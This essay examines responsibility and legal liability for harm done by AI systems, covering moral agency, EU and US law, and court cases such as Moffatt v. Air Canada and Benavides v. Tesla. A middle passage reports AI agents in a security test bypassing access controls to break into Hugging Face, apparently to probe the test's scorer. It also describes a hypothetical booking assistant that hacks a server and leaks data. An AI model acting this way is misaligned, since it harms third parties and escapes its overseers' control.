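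Some evidence suggests that companies already assign responsibility even when the control condition is not met. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don't fully control* (2026) reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, which found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were answering for AI systems they did not fully control. Seventy per cent of respondents said that their businesses were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. These figures are rough, because IBM sells products for managing AI and the executives were describing their own situation.

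### From agency to responsibility and back

Neither Matthias's argument nor any of these replies depends on whether the machine is an agent. A learning dispatcher could be unpredictable to its maker without having beliefs or desires, so someone who denies that any machine is an agent still has to deal with the responsibility gap Matthias describes. The fact that a machine is not an agent does not show that some person must be to blame, since a landslide is not an agent either, and often nobody is to blame for one.

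Agency does not imply responsibility either. Young children and animals do things on purpose without deserving blame for them. Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can act wrongly, and a *responsible* moral agent can also be responsible for doing so. An older child who bullies a classmate might act wrongly without being fully responsible. On Semler's view, existing AI systems are neither kind, because they lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons.

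Her distinction clarifies what a real responsibility gap would be. If a machine could act wrongly but could not be responsible, there would be a wrong with nobody to answer for it. On her account, today's systems do not reach the first level, so what they do is closer to misfortune than to wrongdoing, except where people have been careless with them.

Companies show that people can assign responsibility without first settling a dispute about agency. Nobody had to prove that a corporation has intentions before Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash. Some philosophers do think that companies are agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold views that do not match those of its members. For example, three directors have to decide whether to replace a lift's brake, and they agree that they should do so only if it is worn and they can afford a new one:

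| Director | Is it worn? | Can we afford it? | Replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Suppose two of a company's three directors think a brake is worn, and two think the company can afford a new one, but only one believes both and so favours replacing it. If the company's policy is to vote on the two reasons and act on the results, it will replace the brake even though most directors are against doing so. List and Pettit take such cases to show that the company's judgement is not simply a sum of its members' judgements. Critics reply that the three directors and the voting rule explain everything that happened.

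Courts can leave this argument unresolved because a company has money to pay with and people who can apologise, change its procedures or go to prison. A lift dispatcher has none of these. The case of companies therefore shows that *liability* does not require agency, but it does not show that blaming something makes sense when it is not an agent and nobody can answer for it.

### Whom people blame

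In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control, one of whom could override the other. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. A juror who had heard days of evidence might judge differently, but the result suggests that a driver who fails to correct an automated car may take more than her share of the blame.

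Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, studied the people who give machines instructions. Their 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, used tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting a die roll for money. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the results themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75 per cent were honest. When they could give the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent were.

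These participants could foresee what "maximise profit" would lead to. They seem to have found it easier to cheat when they did not have to spell out the lie. This is a practical reason to be wary of excuses based on what a machine worked out for itself, since people can use vague instructions to get a result without asking for it.

Neither experiment establishes who *deserves* blame, because most people can be wrong about that. But people's reactions matter when a machine does harm and no human is at fault. Tollon describes a *retribution gap*, in which people badly want to punish somebody but nobody is suitable. The danger is that they will punish whoever was nearest.

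### "A computer can never be held accountable"

People who doubt that machines should make important decisions often quote the statement, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training page, that a computer cannot be held accountable and therefore must not make management decisions. The page's origin is uncertain. Willison believes a Twitter user first posted the image online in February 2017, and Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) gives the date as 17 February. The original had reportedly turned up among somebody's father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019.

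IBM's archivists could not find the page, but this is weak evidence against the story because branch offices commonly produced material that never reached the archive. Text showing through from another sheet supports the story. It lists a computer's authority, responsibility and accountability, and gives the last as "none whatsoever", a detail most hoaxers would not take the trouble to add. On IBM's own website, Bonderud (2025) credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but this adds little because the company has no copy to check. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down". The page is probably genuine, but the evidence consists of photographs and one person's account, and nothing shows that the slogan was ever IBM policy.

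The inference also depends on the premise that only something accountable may make a management decision. A company could reject that premise by letting a computer decide which lifts to service first while a named manager agrees to answer for the results.

Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, disputes the first half instead. He thinks people who repeat the line mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He grants this but says that punishment is only a means to an end, and that we monitor computers more closely than people and correct them more easily. If a hundred lifts run the same faulty dispatcher, engineers can fix all of them overnight, which no manager could do with a hundred careless employees. The repair would prevent the next long wait on the 34th floor, but it wouldn't give the executive who missed his meeting an explanation for the last one.

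## How the law assigns harm done by AI systems

Legislators who want special rules for AI first have to decide which machines those rules cover. The EU's AI Act (2024) covers most learned systems but not ordinary lifts. Who pays after an accident is a separate question, which courts have mostly answered with older law.

### Which machines count as AI

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It must also *infer* from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that automatically carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons".

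The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The autonomy condition is easy to meet. A system that waits for input still meets it if it generates an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Needing a button press therefore does not by itself exclude a lift. Adaptiveness means learning during use, and it is optional because the definition says a system "may" have it.

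Inference is the main feature that separates AI from ordinary automation. The Commission looks mainly at whether a system's developers built it with either machine learning or methods that reason from encoded knowledge. A system that only follows fixed rules written by people counts as "basic data processing". The table applies the definition to three machines that the Commission does not discuss.

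| Machine | Some autonomy? | Learns during use? | Infers? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift under collective control | Yes, on a generous reading: it selects its next stop from the stored calls | No | No: engineers wrote the rules | No |
| Autopilot holding altitude | Yes, once the crew has engaged it | No: its running total changes, but its formula does not | No: engineers wrote the formula and chose the gains | No |
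| Amsterdam lift dispatcher | Yes | No: its training had ended | Yes: it got its policy from reinforcement learning | Probably |

The Amsterdam lift dispatcher is only a probable case because the guidelines exclude some machine learning that improves established optimisation methods. One of their examples is a satellite network that uses learned traffic predictions to allocate power and bandwidth, and performs about as well as older methods. The dispatcher allocates lifts in a similar way, and with one lift per call it also roughly matched the older method. But the Commission intended the exclusion for learning that makes a calculation more efficient, whereas the dispatcher learned which decisions to make.

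The boundary is also unclear for programs that do not learn. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them by hand-written rules. A conventional dispatcher that searches for the best assignment of lifts to calls could be classified either way. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticised the version that the Commission released that February.

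The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the EU's AI Act. A dispatcher that only decides which lift car answers a call would probably be one of them. A learned system that checked whether a lift's doors were clear would be a safety component, which the Act generally treats as high-risk. Its maker would have to meet requirements that include testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

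The definition also mentions "objectives", and the Commission accepts implicit ones that an observer deduces from the system's behaviour, which is close to how Dennett attributes desires. A company therefore cannot escape the definition by arguing that its system doesn't really want anything.

### Companies that point to the machine

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved passengers. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* in The Business Times reports that the chatbot told him he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot's answer was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him.

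Moffatt v. Air Canada is famous for the claim that the airline's chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. That phrase was the tribunal's summary of what the airline was in effect suggesting, and the tribunal called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had not explained how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need to know. The result would have been the same whether the chatbot was a language model or a menu of prewritten answers.

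American law reaches a similar result by denying that software is an agent in the legal sense. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was on "a frolic of his own", doing something unrelated to the job, but a company cannot use this defence for a tool. If philosophers persuaded judges that AI agents act on their own intentions, companies might therefore find it easier to avoid liability.

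California has ruled out one version of that defence by statute. AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker, in an article on Mondaq, stresses that the statute is narrow. It does not make anyone liable without fault, and defendants can still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault.

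Under a rule like California's, the building manager whose AI agent hired an unqualified repair firm could not defend herself against an injured passenger's claim by saying that the AI chose the firm. She could still argue that she had limited the agent to an official list of qualified firms and that the list was wrong. The court would decide whether she had been careless.

Courts can also treat an AI system as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let several claims proceed, including some about the product's design. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true and did not need to decide whether a chatbot has a mind.

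### Europe's new rules on defective products

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

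The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If the product can keep learning after it is sold, the court must consider the effect of that ability. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

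This almost directly answers the manufacturer in Matthias's example, who pointed out that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Manufacturers can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from software, updates or connected services they still controlled. They are also liable if the product became unsafe because they failed to supply a necessary update. Matthias's executive would still get nothing for his missed meeting, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not such business losses.

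The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect inside a system that nobody can read. Once the injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise.

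A passenger injured by lift doors controlled by a trained network would therefore not have to explain what was wrong with the network's numbers. She could rely on what usually causes such accidents, much as courts infer negligence when a lift suddenly falls. She would still need some evidence that a defect was likely, which may be hard to find for a new kind of machine.

A manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although individual countries may remove this defence. The maker of a learned system might escape liability by arguing that no available test would have uncovered a particular harmful response. Courts will have to decide how that argument fits with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour.

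### Two kinds of autopilot

Tesla's "Autopilot", like the aircraft device of the same name, leaves a person in charge. The version Tesla sold in 2019 could keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed, but the driver had to watch the road. Drivers need no special training to use Tesla's system, whereas pilots train on their autopilots. A driver may also have only a second or two to take over, while a pilot at cruising height usually has more time.

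On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, he dropped his phone and bent over to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

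In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, who had already settled, 67 per cent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million.

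The two sides disagreed about what people had done, not about whether the car was an agent. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which the company said overrode Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled him about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. A manufacturer's description of its system can affect how closely people supervise it, so it seems reasonable to count that description as a possible cause.

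Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeal court. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). The case was still undecided on 9 November 2026, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict.

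### Break-ins that nobody ordered

McGee had switched Autopilot on himself, but in 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. The best-known case is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a security test had joined the attack.

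According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, which it called the most severe activity of its kind it had identified. It attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity, which included bypassing access controls and entering internal systems. Independent researchers also linked the agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry, and OpenAI has said it is investigating that claim.

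OpenAI can admit that its agents did these things without accepting legal liability for them. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued the company under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

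Intent is the hardest part of such cases. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff meant to give the agents a difficult test, but there is no sign that they meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour looks more purposeful, and METR thought the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. But an agent is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. If no person had the required intent, there may have been no crime, even though somebody's product caused real damage.

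Negligence does not require intent, but it does require that the harm was foreseeable, and this is a problem with AI systems. A May 2026 discussion paper from a Singapore government agency, described in The Business Times, gives the example of an AI personal assistant that has to enrol its user in a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the assistant breaks into it and leaks other people's information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have asked her first, but did not because it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

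To be liable, a company generally needs to have foreseen only the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A bank that uses a trading program can foresee losses without predicting the particular fault. It is less obvious that the provider of a class-booking assistant should foresee a break-in. After the events of 2026, however, a developer would find it harder to claim that nobody had thought of such behaviour.

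### A bill and the small print

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions. Despite that headline, the liability would fall on people and companies:

- An *operator* would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
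- A *developer* would face criminal and civil liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The developer's part of the bill avoids the problem of intent because liability depends on what the developer knew and what safeguards it built. The operator's part is harder to apply. In MeriTalk's summary, the *agent* "recklessly causes" damage. In criminal law, someone is reckless if she is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway, so a court that took this wording literally would have to decide whether software can be aware of a risk. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead wrote that users would be liable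 "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply because it concerns the user's state of mind.

Courts would also have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable". At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents do so much so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail. He added that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026). A developer's promise that a person would check every step would therefore hardly prove that it had been careful.

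The Accountability Act is not law. On 18 November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among proposals for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto the Act.

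Meanwhile, some companies are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A building manager who accepts such terms may be unable to recover losses from the provider.

But contracts bind only the people who agree to them. A passenger hurt in the badly repaired lift did not agree to the contract, so she can still sue the provider if the law gives her a claim. If the manager has also promised to *indemnify* the provider, the manager may have to reimburse the provider for what it pays the passenger. The contract then determines which company bears the cost, but the passenger is compensated only if at least one of them can pay.

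Another bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would regulate such terms. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

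### Attribution and dog ownership

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, think courts can deal with intent without looking inside a machine. Courts already infer people's intentions from their actions and attribute intentions to companies. In a white paper that the Mondaq article discusses, Gervais and Nay distinguish an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct to people. A court could treat the system's conduct as intentional for the purpose of a particular law, then assign responsibility to a developer, user or other party rather than to the system itself.

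They propose five factors for deciding when to treat conduct as intentional:

- *autonomy and initiative*: how far the system went beyond what a person told it to do;
- *goal persistence*: whether it kept pursuing an objective when something got in its way;
- *inducement of reliance*: whether its designers meant people to trust it or become attached to it;
- *opacity*: whether anybody can explain or reconstruct what it did;
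- *deployment context*: whether the setting was dangerous or the users were vulnerable.

An ordinary lift scores low on most of these. It does what the buttons and rules require, and it stops if a door sticks. The class-booking assistant scores high on the first two because it went far beyond its instructions and found a way past an obstacle. Goal persistence also resembles Bennett's test for wants, which requires different kinds of behaviour to share a goal.

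The proposal's weakness is that it gives more guidance on when to attribute conduct than on whom to attribute it to. If four organisations each contributed to a bad repair, the five factors may show that the AI's conduct was intentional for legal purposes without showing how to divide liability among them. Opacity is also an odd sign of intention, since a faulty lift controller's behaviour can be hard to reconstruct too. It makes more sense as a reason to hold a company responsible for keeping poor records.

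Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center base their model of accountability on ownership. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes the model, which borrows from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them.

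| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | *Pomeranian*: New York City's chatbot, which wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | *Fox*: an open-source language model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | *Pit bull*: a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients | *Wolf*: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

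The owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls would be responsible for the harm their dogs do, and pit bulls would be regulated more closely. The law would mostly tolerate foxes. The group wants regulation to keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities, and Kolt also wants new infrastructure to make AI agents more visible to regulators.

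The model is easy to apply to machines that stay in one place. A lift has an owner whom an inspector can find, so a dangerous lift would count as a pit bull. An agent that gets loose is harder to classify. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an identifiable owner, which acknowledged them, so they seem more like pit bulls that escaped from a yard. Calling them wolves could even help a careless company by suggesting that the company is no longer responsible for an agent once the agent is out of control.

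Gervais and Nay would have courts look for a person or company responsible for an AI system's conduct. Weinstock also considers systems that cannot be traced to anyone. He suggests holding such an AI itself liable, as the law does a corporation, with insurance pools or government funds to compensate victims.

### Should an AI be a legal person?

A *legal person* can have rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Kolt identifies Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) as the seminal article on whether an AI system could have this status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the EU never created that status. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

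Supporters of legal personhood for AI systems can point out that companies are legal persons although they have no brains or bodies. If an AI system had its own money or insurance, an injured passenger could claim against one defendant without working out which of four companies was at fault. Personhood might also help if an AI agent had been earning money for years and nobody could find its makers.

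The main objection to legal personhood for AI systems is that it could protect the makers at the victim's expense. Suppose a firm registers its repair-booking AI as a legal person and gives it £10,000, and the AI then causes a passenger an injury that costs £500,000. If only the AI is liable, the passenger gets 2 per cent of her loss. If the firm is also liable, personhood adds very little. Legislators could instead require the firm to insure its AI, as many countries require drivers to insure their cars, and the passenger would still have one place to claim.

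Making the AI liable might also weaken the incentive to build it safely. Hawley argues that developers would train their agents more carefully if they were liable for the damage those agents caused. A financial penalty does not deter an AI system unless somebody has trained it to avoid losing money, and the people who could retrain it would have less reason to do so if the AI were liable instead of them.

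It would also be hard to identify the legal person. If 700 copies of a model join an attack, the law might count one person or 700, and a company could replace the model the following week. Corporations change their staff too, but a public register shows that the same corporation still exists and still owes its debts. An AI register could provide similar continuity, but only for registered systems, which would exclude most rogue ones.

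Even an untraceable AI agent with money might not need full personhood. Maritime law has long allowed people to bring a claim against a ship itself, so a court can have the ship seized and sold to pay them when its owner is out of reach. A similar procedure could let a court seize an AI agent's account. This would treat the agent as a defendant for one limited purpose without giving it any rights, and it would work only if the account held funds.
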